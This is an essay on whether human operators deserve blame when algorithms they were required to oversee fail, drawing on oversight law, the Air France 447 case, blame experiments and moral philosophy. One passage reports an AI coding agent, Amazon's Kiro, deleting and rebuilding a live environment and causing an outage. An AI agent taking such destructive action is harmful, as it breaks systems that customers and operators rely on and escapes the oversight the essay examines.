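# Blaming human operators for the failures of algorithms they were required to oversee

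## Who oversees algorithms, and what it means to blame them

Human oversight of an algorithm means that a person checks its output in a particular case to catch errors. Judges see a risk score before they decide whether to release a defendant. Child-protection staff see a prediction before they decide which families to investigate, and welfare officers approve or reject benefit decisions drafted by software. Outside government, radiologists read scans alongside a program's suggested diagnosis, and safety drivers sit at the wheel of self-driving test cars. A law or an employer's rule often requires this oversight.

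Legislators like requiring human oversight of algorithms because it seems to combine the consistency of software with human judgment about individual cases. It also ties every decision to a person who could, on paper, have stopped it if it turns out to be wrong. That person is often a front-line employee who neither chose the software nor set the pace of the work. Ben Green studied these requirements at the University of Michigan and, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), proposed a middle course between holding such employees fully accountable and excusing them. Green uses "human oversight" to mean only the judgment people exercise when an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision, which excludes public task forces, people's councils and other less direct ways of governing an algorithm.

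### The operator, the deployer and the vendor

The *operator* is the person whose job is to supervise an algorithm's outputs and who can, at least on paper, correct or stop them. The *deployer* is the agency or company that decides to use the algorithm and sets the operator's working conditions. The *vendor* builds or sells the algorithm. An agency that writes its own software is both deployer and vendor.

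The word "operator" causes confusion because its meaning varies. In the EU's AI Act, it is a collective term for providers (roughly, vendors), deployers and other firms in the supply chain. Researchers on oversight tend to use it for the clerk who works with the system. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), for example, an operator may monitor single outputs while a domain expert reviews borderline cases, developers study the system's behaviour over time and a compliance officer watches how front-line staff and developers communicate. All of them oversee the system in some sense, but only the operator is named on the individual case.

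These parties have unequal control over the outcome. The deployer chooses whether to use an algorithm and which one. It also sets the caseload, which limits the time available for each case, and arranges the training, though it depends on the vendor to explain how the system tends to fail. The vendor makes most of the design decisions, including what data the system uses, whether the screen shows reasons or a confidence score, and how easily a user can override a result. The operator decides only whether to accept, change, or stop each output.

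Even the authority to override an algorithm can be nominal. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a profiling algorithm that Polish job centres used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could override the category, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

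Legislators have partly recognised this division of control. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority (*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 2026). Both duties fall on organisations. Neither is yet in force for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions about public benefits, because the EU postponed those obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

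Canada's federal government goes further and makes a senior official responsible. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the Assistant Deputy Minister in charge of a programme, or someone else the head of the department names, to complete and publish an impact assessment before a system goes into use. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even where an officer makes the final decision, so the senior official is still responsible for the assessment in those cases.

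### Three kinds of oversight requirement

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about contested American risk-assessment tools. He sorted them by the main word or phrase each used to describe the human's role and found three approaches.

Twenty of the documents, all legislation, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Their model is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Twelve of these laws also let the affected person ask for a human to review the decision afterwards. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links Article 22 to an €825 million fine on Uber. Read literally,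 however, the restrictions don't apply if a human is even nominally involved, and Green points out that this gives organisations a reason to add a person who merely rubber-stamps the output.

Fourteen documents emphasise human discretion, the freedom to override an algorithm. When staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate, they consult an algorithmic score of how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. In response to concerns that the score would dictate the outcome, the county stated that supervisors have "full discretion over call screening decisions". Only one of the fourteen documents is enacted law. Ten concern the contested American tools, and their issuers include developers, agencies that had adopted a tool and two state supreme courts that had approved the use of one. Much of the assurance that staff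 can override an algorithm therefore comes from organisations with an interest in defending one.

The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human involvement, to prevent rubber-stamping. One is the Washington State Legislature's *Facial Recognition* statute, passed in 2020. It requires state and local agencies that use facial recognition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects to subject those decisions to meaningful human review, defined as review by one or more people who have had the required training and "who have the authority to alter the decision under review". The training must cover the technology's capabilities and limitations, and how to interpret and act on its output. The definition sets no minimum time for review, so a trained reviewer with authority to change the decision would satisfy it even with only thirty seconds per match.

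Since Green's survey, the United Kingdom has combined the "solely" and "meaningful" approaches. Under Article 22A of the UK's version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change took effect on 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, gives an example in *Meaningful human involvement*. A hiring manager weighs up the successful applicant's score, profile and answers, but rejects another applicant with a click because an automated process gave a low score. Only the successful applicant's case had meaningful human involvement.

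According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, the regulator's draft guidance also requires the reviewer to act while the decision can still change, be able to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the relevant data. This is stricter than asking whether a person was present. It is also awkward for the employee, whose name stays attached to a click that the regulator would not count as human judgment.

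### Blame, answerability and liability

To call an operator "responsible" for a harm can mean several things, and an operator may owe one of them without owing the rest.

*Blame* is the judgment that someone did wrong and is at fault for it. Philosophers often treat blame as a response to that judgment instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry describes it as a response that may follow once we judge a person morally responsible for bad or wrong behaviour, and adds that many writers take blameworthiness to involve liability to sanction. On either account, a person is not blameworthy merely for being part of the chain of causes.

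*Answerability* is the duty to explain what happened, and it can exist without fault. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) defends a strict form of it, in which someone always owes an account of any harm that falls within their role, whether or not they did anything wrong. Two parties can each owe a full account of the same harm. In the paper, those parties are the person who directs an AI agent and the company that provides it, not an employee who reviews outputs, but the distinction between answerability and fault applies to the employee too. Compensation, unlike explanation, has to be divided between the parties, because the victim's loss is a limited amount.

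*Discipline* is a sanction by an employer, such as a warning or dismissal. The Detroit police department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer after officers arrested the wrong man based on a faulty facial-recognition match. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Civil liability usually means compensation, and an employer can be liable for what an employee did, sometimes even when the employer was not at fault. *Criminal guilt* is a court's finding that a person committed an offence. It requires the strongest proof and, for most serious offences, a culpable state of mind.

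Suppose a bank employee reviews automated requests to freeze accounts. She reads one file carefully and approves the freeze because the file contains a false record she cannot detect. As a result, the customer misses a rent payment. The employee owes an explanation of what she saw and why she approved the freeze, but she is not at fault, so blame, discipline and prosecution would be misplaced. The bank may still owe the customer money. Suppose instead that she approved the freeze without opening the file, and the customer really was a fraudster. Nobody has a loss to recover, but she did wrong, and her manager would have good reason to discipline her.

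*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) separates oversight from accountability, a word that tends to cover both. Under the AI Act, oversight is a control that the deployer must put in place, whereas accountability under the GDPR stays with the organisation. In the book's example, a reviewer approves account freezes while handling three hundred proposals a day, and her approvals do not transfer accountability to her. A reviewer with neither the information nor the authority to prevent the failure is what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a whole system. The book presents its conclusion about accountability as a proposition, not as settled law, because no court has yet divided responsibility between the party behind an AI agent and the person reviewing the agent's work.

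### The benefits officer

In a hypothetical case, a government department buys software that recommends whether to continue, change or stop each claimant's payments. The department requires a benefits officer to review every recommendation before it takes effect, and the officer has the authority to reject any of them.

The officer must review 240 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which leaves two minutes for each, but a full check takes 12 minutes. Five per cent of the recommendations are wrong. One of the wrong ones is to stop payments to a family that is entitled to them. The officer approves it, and the family loses its income.

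In this case the officer is the operator, the department is the deployer and the software company is the vendor. The numbers are made up, but the working conditions are realistic. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that matched tax data against welfare records between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for validating automated debt notices. The EDPS reports that many processed the notices without proper review, under internal policies and performance targets that prioritized volume over accuracy.

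### Green's proposal

Green addresses such cases in a footnote to a passage about making agency leaders justify an algorithm before they adopt it. If leaders adopt a flawed or unjust algorithm with no evidence that staff can oversee it, he argues, they should not be able to shift the blame to staff for failing at a task that nobody should have given them. He applies this even to many cases where the operator appears to be at fault. Still, he writes that human operators "should not be completely immune from accountability, but their accountability should be ..." according to whether the agency should have been using the algorithm at all and whether it was reasonable to expect staff to oversee it as the agency wanted.

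*Tempered accountability* is accountability that is reduced but not eliminated. Green does not say how much it should be reduced, or whether the reduction applies equally to blame, discipline and damages. It seems unlikely to apply to answerability in the same way, because a benefits officer who had no time for a full check can still be asked what was on the screen. Green was writing about government agencies, although he notes that much of his analysis also holds outside government.

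His two conditions give anyone judging a particular failure two questions to ask before examining the operator's conduct. Should the department have been using this software to decide whether families keep their income? And could a competent, diligent officer with 240 recommendations to get through by the end of the day have provided the oversight the department required?

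## Why blame tends to reach the operator first

When a benefits officer approves a decision made by software, the case file records the officer's name and the date and time of the approval, so the name is on record before anyone asks whether the officer could have caught an error. The facts that might excuse the officer, such as the caseload and the software's error rate, take longer to find, and the organisations that hold them may prefer not to publish them.

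People who judge such a case therefore start by picturing one person who acted, with everyone else in the background. Experiments suggest that they also judge a machine's part in a failure differently from a person's. Anyone applying Green's two questions has to correct for both effects and needs to know roughly how large they are, because overcorrecting would excuse operators who deserve the blame.

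### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for an operator who absorbs the blame for a whole system's failure. The name comes from the part of a car that folds in a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology by letting blame fall on the nearest human operator. Elish notes that this can happen accidentally or intentionally. She studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, but argues that these perceptions can also influence official reports and the law.

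One of her two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water in the system and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but it too concluded that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

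Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She objects that the coverage concentrated on them and neglected the control room's designers and the managers who had known for weeks about a clogging pipe and chosen not to shut the reactor down.

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly entered a certain incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error implying that it had not, and the technician would then repeat the dose. Press reports blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians had also had no sign of trouble except their patients' pain. On Elish's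 account, operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and highly publicised, and when they could see that something was going wrong. Three famous accidents are too few to establish this pattern, but it is a plausible guide to when we should be suspicious of blame placed on an operator.

### Air France 447

Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The aircraft was an Airbus A330, in which the pilot's controls send instructions to a computer, which moves the aircraft. In the usual mode, called Normal Law, the computer overrides any command that would cause a stall, where the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. If the computer loses a sensor reading it needs, it switches to Alternate Law, which doesn't have that protection.

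While the aircraft was over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft went into Alternate Law. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled back on the stick, which raised the nose, and a synthetic voice announced a stall. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he kept pulling back. The other pilot tried to take over. Neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back.

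The automation then made the situation harder to understand. As the angle of the wings reached 41 degrees, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, while wrongly raising the nose silenced it. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, and all 228 people on board died.

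France's accident investigation bureau concluded in 2012 that the frozen tubes had started the chain of events and that the crew's responses had ultimately led to the crash. It also listed the pilots' communication and training, and the system's feedback to them, among the causes. Elish found that American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN's report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had recognised a problem with icing in this model's Pitot tubes and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this aircraft.

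Elish herself writes that the pilots of Flight 447 had enough information to react and, at more than 30,000 feet, could in theory still have recovered. She argues that years of flying highly automated aircraft had left them badly prepared to use that information, since both junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where pilots monitor more than they fly. The case is therefore better evidence that public attention can narrow to the last people who acted than that those people did nothing wrong.

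### The 2026 judgment

For now, the outcome of the criminal case against the two companies differs from the early news coverage. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, an appeal chamber sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the trial court found that the companies had made some errors of "imprudence" but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident. Prosecutors appealed, and on 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

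The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists each company's faults. Airbus had underestimated how serious the loss of airspeed readings was. It kept the failure rated as "major", when a rating of "dangerous" would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded, and it was slow to warn airlines. It had not introduced a suitable stall recovery procedure before the accident, and the cockpit display did not explain the source of the failure in the first seconds, when this would have helped the crew react properly. Air France had not trained its pilots suitably for this situation. It had also made too little use of reports from its own crews, who had repeatedly met the same icing problem in 2008 and 2009.

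The court held that each of these faults contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. It rejected outright the companies' argument that the pilots' mistakes alone caused the crash and so broke the chain of causation leading back to the manufacturer. Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* quotes the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, who faulted the trial court for ignoring "the existence of the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". On this reasoning, the pilots' mistakes resulted partly from what the companies had failed to tell and teach them, so those mistakes could not clear the companies.

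It is less clear how far the judgment excuses the pilots. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". But the list of faults describes the companies' negligence only as contributing to the disaster, which leaves open whether others contributed too. The pilots died in the crash and were not on trial, so the court did not need to decide how much blame they deserved.

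Seventeen years after the crash, competent people still disagree about where responsibility for it begins, and the convictions may not stand. Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews questions of law. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026), a statement from the day of the verdict, points out that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the submissions of the public prosecutors. A lawyer for the families told Reuters that another full retrial was possible if the Cour de cassation found fault with the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The same article contrasts the official crash report, which focused mainly on the pilots, with the wider set of causes that the court described.

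### Experiments on who gets the blame

Famous accidents can't show how strongly people tend to blame the operator, because nobody can rerun them with a different operator or machine. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, the legal scholar Joseph Avery calls Elish's evidence anecdotal and tests her idea with experiments. He recruited Americans eligible for jury service through an online platform and asked them about handoffs, in which a machine passes control, or information for a decision, to a person.

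In the first study, 30 people read about 16 accidents involving a car that drives itself until it encounters a situation it can't handle, then alerts the human to take over. They rated fault for each accident on a scale from 0 (the human driver was definitely at fault) to 100 (the AI was definitely at fault), with 50 meaning equal fault. Avery then repeated the study with two new groups of 30, replacing the AI at the top of the scale with its developers for one group and with the company that created it for the other.

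A later study had 130 participants read a story about a bail decision. In one version, an AI with an excellent record rated a 26-year-old Black defendant as high-risk and recommended bail of $40,000, when $5,000 would arguably have been more usual. The judge set bail at the recommended amount. The man could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dismissed, and researchers later concluded that the decision possibly resulted from racial bias. Half of the participants read this version, and the other half read one in which a human expert made the recommendation. In a follow-up, 80 more people read the AI version, and half of them also read a passage on how handoffs put the recipient at a disadvantage.

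| Who might be at fault | Participants | Mean score (0 = the human driver or judge) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or AI | 30 | 12.5 | 7.0 to 18.1 |
| Driver or AI's developers | 30 | 12.5 | 7.8 to 17.1 |
| Driver or AI's company | 30 | 15.4 | 9.5 to 21.2 |
| Judge or AI | 65 | 37.6 | 31.9 to 43.3 |
| Judge or human expert | 65 | 46.8 | 41.3 to 52.3 |
| Judge or AI, no passage on handoffs | 40 | 38.3 | 32.7 to 43.9 |
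| Judge or AI, with the passage | 40 | 49.4 | 40.5 to 58.4 |

Avery calls the pattern "fumble bias". The car scores are the most dramatic but are weak evidence of bias. In every accident the human was driving when the car crashed, and in eight of the sixteen the human had been driving for at least ten minutes. One driver had been at the wheel for an hour before hitting another vehicle while changing lanes. Blaming that driver seems right, and the average score was 7.7. The descriptions also don't mention any mistake by the AI beyond handing over control when it did, although Avery thinks many of them clearly suggest that the AI and its process were to blame.

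Participants made some allowance for a sudden handoff. When the crash came within about a minute of the handoff, the mean score against the AI was 16.5, about twice the 8.5 for accidents that came later. The highest score, 27.0, was for an accident in which the driver had to take over in a heavy rainstorm after the AI had been driving for hours, and crashed moments later. Even this driver got most of the fault. Participants made no allowance for lack of practice. The mean score against the AI was 11.8 when the car handed over less than once a month, and 12.6 when it did so a couple of times on a typical trip. Human-factors researchers have found that skills fade when automation takes over, so participants may have overlooked a real disadvantage for drivers who rarely had to take control.

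Thirty people per group is a small sample, but the preference for blaming the driver was so large that a bigger sample would be unlikely to reverse it. Sample size matters more in the bail studies, where two p-values are only slightly below the usual threshold of 0.05. The gap between the AI and the human expert was about nine points (p = 0.02), and the effect of the passage on handoffs was about eleven points (p = 0.04). Two separate groups gave nearly the same score, 37.6 and 38.3, to the same AI story, which adds some support. The score of 46.8 for the human expert does not prove that people split the fault evenly between two humans, because its confidence interval runs from 41 to 52.

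Participants also read in the bail story that the human judge was "ultimately responsible" and had to review every case. Those who put more fault on the judge were therefore partly following instructions. The human-expert version contained the same statement, so it can't easily explain the nine-point gap between the versions, but it may well explain part of the difference between 37.6 and an even split. Still, laws and workplace policies often name a responsible human in this way, and people who judge a real failure will usually hear about it.

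The passage on handoffs was much stronger than a general warning about human limits. In it, Avery told participants that the judge had no way, when making the decision, to discover whether the AI was right. They still gave the judge about half the fault on average (mean 49.4). Responses also varied more than they did without the passage. Avery suggests this is because some people blamed the judge more after learning that people in this position tend to perform badly.

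A real court could hardly give jurors that passage, because it answers the question they are there to decide. Avery proposes milder remedies, such as jury instructions that separate causation from moral blame, or having jurors decide what caused the harm before they consider liability. He has not tested either. He also told his participants to go with their gut, and they answered alone, whereas jurors hear evidence and argue with one another.

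### When people blame the machine too

Other experiments have had more mixed results. Edmond Awad and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), asked people about hypothetical cases in which a car controlled by two drivers killed a pedestrian. Sometimes one driver was a human and the other a machine. If only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less.

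These results limit how far anyone can generalise from Avery. People are willing to blame a machine when its mistake is obvious and the human made none. The tendency to blame the human appears when both have erred, which is the usual situation in human oversight, because the system has produced a bad output and the operator has failed to stop it. The benefits officer is in that position, and everyone can see that the officer approved a wrong recommendation.

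*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, suggests that operators can also attract more blame by disagreeing with a machine. Mock jurors considered a radiologist whose patient sued over a missed abnormality. In the version about a brain bleed, about 56 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI, and about 73 per cent did when an AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not. When the AI had missed it too, 50 per cent sided with the patient, which was not reliably different from the result without AI.

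Agreeing with the AI therefore gave the radiologist little or no protection, and disagreeing with it made things worse. This effect differs from fumble bias in that participants treated the AI's correct answer as evidence that a careful reader could have seen the bleed. That is partly reasonable, but less so if the AI raises many false alarms, since a radiologist who is right to dismiss most of them will occasionally dismiss a real one. When the researchers told participants how often the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from about 73 to about 49 per cent. As in Avery's follow-up, information about working conditions made people more lenient, and in this case a hospital could give that information to a court.

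### How overseers judge themselves

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with operators' admissions of blame. Its 274 participants watched ten videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each, the drone met a problem such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the six actions available, depending on the group. In the last video every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for it.

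Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the rest, but those with two felt no less responsible than those with six. Participants' ratings of the developer did not change with the number of options, and the study included no questions about the organisation that would deploy the drone.

None of these participants could have prevented the final crash by choosing a different action. Yet people who chose between two useless actions felt about as responsible as people who chose among six. The participants were amateurs who faced no real consequences, so the result may not carry over to trained staff. But the benefits officer also has two options, approve or reject, and may feel responsible for an error they could not have found in two minutes, so an apology from the officer would be weak evidence of fault.

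### Four explanations for the pull

Elish's own explanation is that blaming the operator protects the technology. Avery finds this unconvincing for his participants, who had no reason to protect self-driving cars or bail software. His objection is fair if Elish means that people blame operators in order to protect the system, but much of her argument doesn't depend on anyone having that motive. She writes that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handoff then goes wrong, the autopilot has still met its certification requirements, so the pilot is the only component left that can have failed.

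Avery looks instead to moral capacity, the ability to make moral judgments. Earlier experiments found that people see someone as more of a cause of a bad outcome if that person did something wrong. In one by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, an administrative assistant and a professor each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving none for an important message. Only the assistants are allowed to take pens, and participants mostly name the professor as the cause of the shortage. Avery argues that a machine can't do wrong in this sense, so blame that might have gone to it moves to the nearest person who can.

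The difference between the AI and the human expert in the bail study fits this explanation, because only the kind of adviser changed. Other parts of Avery's data fit it less well. Participants who thought an actor had more moral capacity tended to assign that actor more fault, but the link was weak. A p-value of 0.02 in a sample of this size means that moral capacity accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation. In a separate study of 35 people, participants put most of the fault on the driver, yet their average answer to whether the driver had behaved morally wrongly was 42, slightly below "unsure" (50) on a scale that started at "definitely not" (0).

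The theory has more trouble explaining why participants blamed the developers, who are people with full moral capacity, no more than they blamed the AI. Avery hypothesizes that a team or a company doesn't look like a single moral actor, and that people would have to find fault with the AI before tracing it back to its makers. A simpler possibility is that people blame whoever was closest to the harm. The driver was at the wheel when the car crashed, whereas the developers had finished their work long before. Closeness can't be the whole explanation, because the judge was equally close to the defendant whether the advice came from software or from a person. But it probably explains much of the car result, and it would also lead people to blame a benefits officer whose approval was the last step before the payments stopped.

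The last explanation is that employers and vendors gain when a failure is blamed on an individual's mistake. Airbus and Air France both denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error. Amazon's account of a December 2025 outage shows how blaming an individual's mistake can be partly accurate and still leave out what matters. A service that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending was down for about 13 hours in part of China. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change the system, and that Kiro had deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on.

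Amazon called the outage "user error, not AI error". According to the company, the engineer had broader access permissions than expected, and the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual change. It added that Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting.

Employees who spoke to the newspaper gave more weight to how the company had set up the work. They said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem on its own, that it had the same permissions as the person using it, and that nobody had needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. One called the outages linked to Amazon's AI tools small but entirely foreseeable.

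The two accounts are compatible on most of the facts. An engineer who gives an agent too much freedom has made a mistake, and Amazon may be right that the agent stayed within its permissions. But "user error" is an odd name for permissions broader than the company expected, unless the user had set them. Amazon later changed its own controls by requiring peer review for access to live systems. It was both using and selling the agent, so it had more reason than most employers to prefer an explanation in which the product was not at fault. To test that explanation, an investigator would need to know who granted the permissions and who decided that one engineer's approval was enough.

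## When an operator can fairly be blamed

An investigator who knew who had set the Amazon engineer's permissions would still need a standard for deciding how much of the blame belongs to the engineer. Moral philosophers have argued about this standard for decades. Their examples usually involve drivers, babysitters and people on beaches, but most of the reasoning also applies to someone who reviews software output.

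### Control, knowledge and a fair opportunity

Most philosophers accept two conditions for blame, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains. For blame to be fair, the person must have had enough control over what they did (the *control condition*) and known enough about what they were doing (the *knowledge condition*). In the entry's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he controlled his finger but didn't know he would start the treadmill, and most people would excuse him unless his ignorance was his own fault.

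Philosophers have suggested that, to be fairly blamed, John would need to have been aware of four things: what he was doing, what made it wrong, what the consequences might be, and that he had an alternative. For the third, many of them require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the consequences.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one standard account of control, on which a person has control if they could have done otherwise. By that measure the benefits officer always has control, because the officer can reject any of the day's 240 recommendations, and a department defending itself will probably point this out. But the officer often can't tell in two minutes whether a recommendation should be rejected. Similarly, a person can turn the dial of a locked safe to any number, but it would be odd to blame them for not opening it if nobody had told them the combination.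 The officer's excuse therefore depends on the knowledge condition at least as much as on control.

Many people would reach the same result through the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers usually credit to Immanuel Kant. Under this principle, a person has no moral duty to do what they cannot do. An officer who has only two minutes for a twelve-minute check therefore has no moral duty to complete it, whatever the department's policy requires.

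The step from duty to blame is more controversial. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, defends the claim that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if, on some occasion, they were able to act otherwise. Storrs-Fox (2025) argues that the reasons for requiring such an ability are weak. Even under van Inwagen's condition, an operator who could not have prevented the harm on the day may still be to blame for a choice made months earlier, because "some occasion" need not be the moment of the harm.

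The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart set a standard for criminal punishment that can also be applied to employees. Greenberg, in *But What Does that Say About Me?*, quotes his rule that the people we punish should have had the "normal capacities, physical and mental, for doing what the law requires" and "a fair opportunity to exercise these capacities". The capacities include thinking before acting and telling a dangerous situation from a harmless one, so Hart did not readily excuse someone who breaks a vase and says he just didn't think. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces back to Aristotle the underlying idea that a responsible person can grasp the relevant considerations and direct their own behaviour.

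The part of Hart's rule about opportunity matters most for operators. An experienced benefits officer has the capacity to find a false record, but the department took away the opportunity when it set the caseload. The pilots of Air France 447 were physically able to lower the nose, so the argument about them is over whether their training had given them a fair chance to recognise that they should.

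Fairness matters even if blaming operators for everything would make them more careful. Hart defends a similar view of punishment in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*. Jeremy Bentham had argued that the law should excuse people whom a threat could not have influenced, because punishing them causes pain for nothing. Hart replied that this doesn't follow, since a legal system without excuses might well deter more crime by removing the hope of faking one. He wanted to keep excuses anyway, because they protect the individual against the claims of everyone else. They let people predict when they will be punished and avoid it through their own choices.

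A benefits officer loses that protection if the department blames them for every wrong approval. At an error rate of five per cent, about twelve of the 240 recommendations the officer reviews on a typical day are wrong, and even the most careful officer will not catch them all. Dismissal is serious enough for Hart's point to apply, even though workplace blame is usually milder than prison.

### Anna, Ben and Carl

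Suppose that three officers in the department each approve a wrong recommendation, and that each approval costs a family its income.

Anna spends her two minutes reading the summary and comparing it with the claimant's last statement. The error is in an employment record that belongs to someone else with the same name, and only the full twelve-minute check would reveal it.

Ben is watching football on his phone and approves without looking. His file contains the same kind of buried error as Anna's.

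Carl is watching the same match. The summary in his file lists the claimant's monthly income as $14,000, but the payslip beside it shows $1,400. Anyone who looked would have noticed the discrepancy.

Anna is not to blame. Carl is to blame both for not looking and for what happened to the family, because one glance would have prevented it. His workload was unreasonable, but it did not stop him from reading two numbers. Ben's case is harder to judge, and cases like his may be common, because people have a reason to stop trying when their workload makes careful review nearly pointless.

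### What Ben did wrong

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, discusses a man who sees a child struggling in the sea. The man thinks he could easily save the child, but he can't be bothered and walks on. He doesn't know that sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer concludes that the man may be responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. The same seems true of Ben, who is to blame for not looking but not for the family's loss, because two minutes of looking would have made no difference.

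Approving the recommendation is not enough to make Ben blameworthy for the loss, even though approving is an action and Fischer himself believes that people can be responsible for actions and consequences they could not have avoided. Anna also approved a recommendation, with the same effect on the family, so if approving were enough, she would be blameworthy too. Ben differs from Anna only in his inattention, which contributed nothing to the loss.

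A better objection is that Ben took a risk with the family's income and the family lost, so we can blame him as we blame a driver who speeds through a village and crashes. But by watching football, Ben added only the risk of missing an error he could have seen. The error that harmed this family was one he could not have seen, because the department allowed two minutes for a twelve-minute job. The lack of time does not excuse Ben for watching football, but it shows that doing so did not cause the family's loss.

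Philosophers have also constructed cases in which someone who could not have acted differently still seems to blame for the result. In Randolph Clarke's example, retold by Fischer, Sam promises to babysit and forgets. A mad scientist was monitoring Sam's thoughts and would have stopped him from remembering, but Sam forgot without any intervention. Clarke holds Sam responsible for breaking his promise, even though he could not have kept it. Clarke and Alison McIntyre explain such cases by what would have happened if the person had decided to act and tried. Sam would have arrived to babysit, whereas sharks would have stopped the man on the beach.

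Suppose that if Carl had lingered over the file, the software would have flashed a warning about his quota, and he would have given in and approved. He never lingered, so the warning never appeared, and he can't use it as an excuse because it played no part in what he did. Suppose instead that his manager would have reversed any rejection, much as some managers in the Polish job centres forbade overrides. Then the family would have lost its income even if Carl had read the payslip and pressed "reject", and he is to blame only for not trying.

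To anyone walking through the office that afternoon, Ben and Carl would have appeared to be doing exactly the same thing. To tell them apart, an investigator has to open the two files and work out what a two-minute look would have revealed. With real errors, that won't always be clear. If a two-minute look finds one buried error in ten, it is more accurate to say that Ben deprived the family of a small chance of having the error caught than to say that he took their income.

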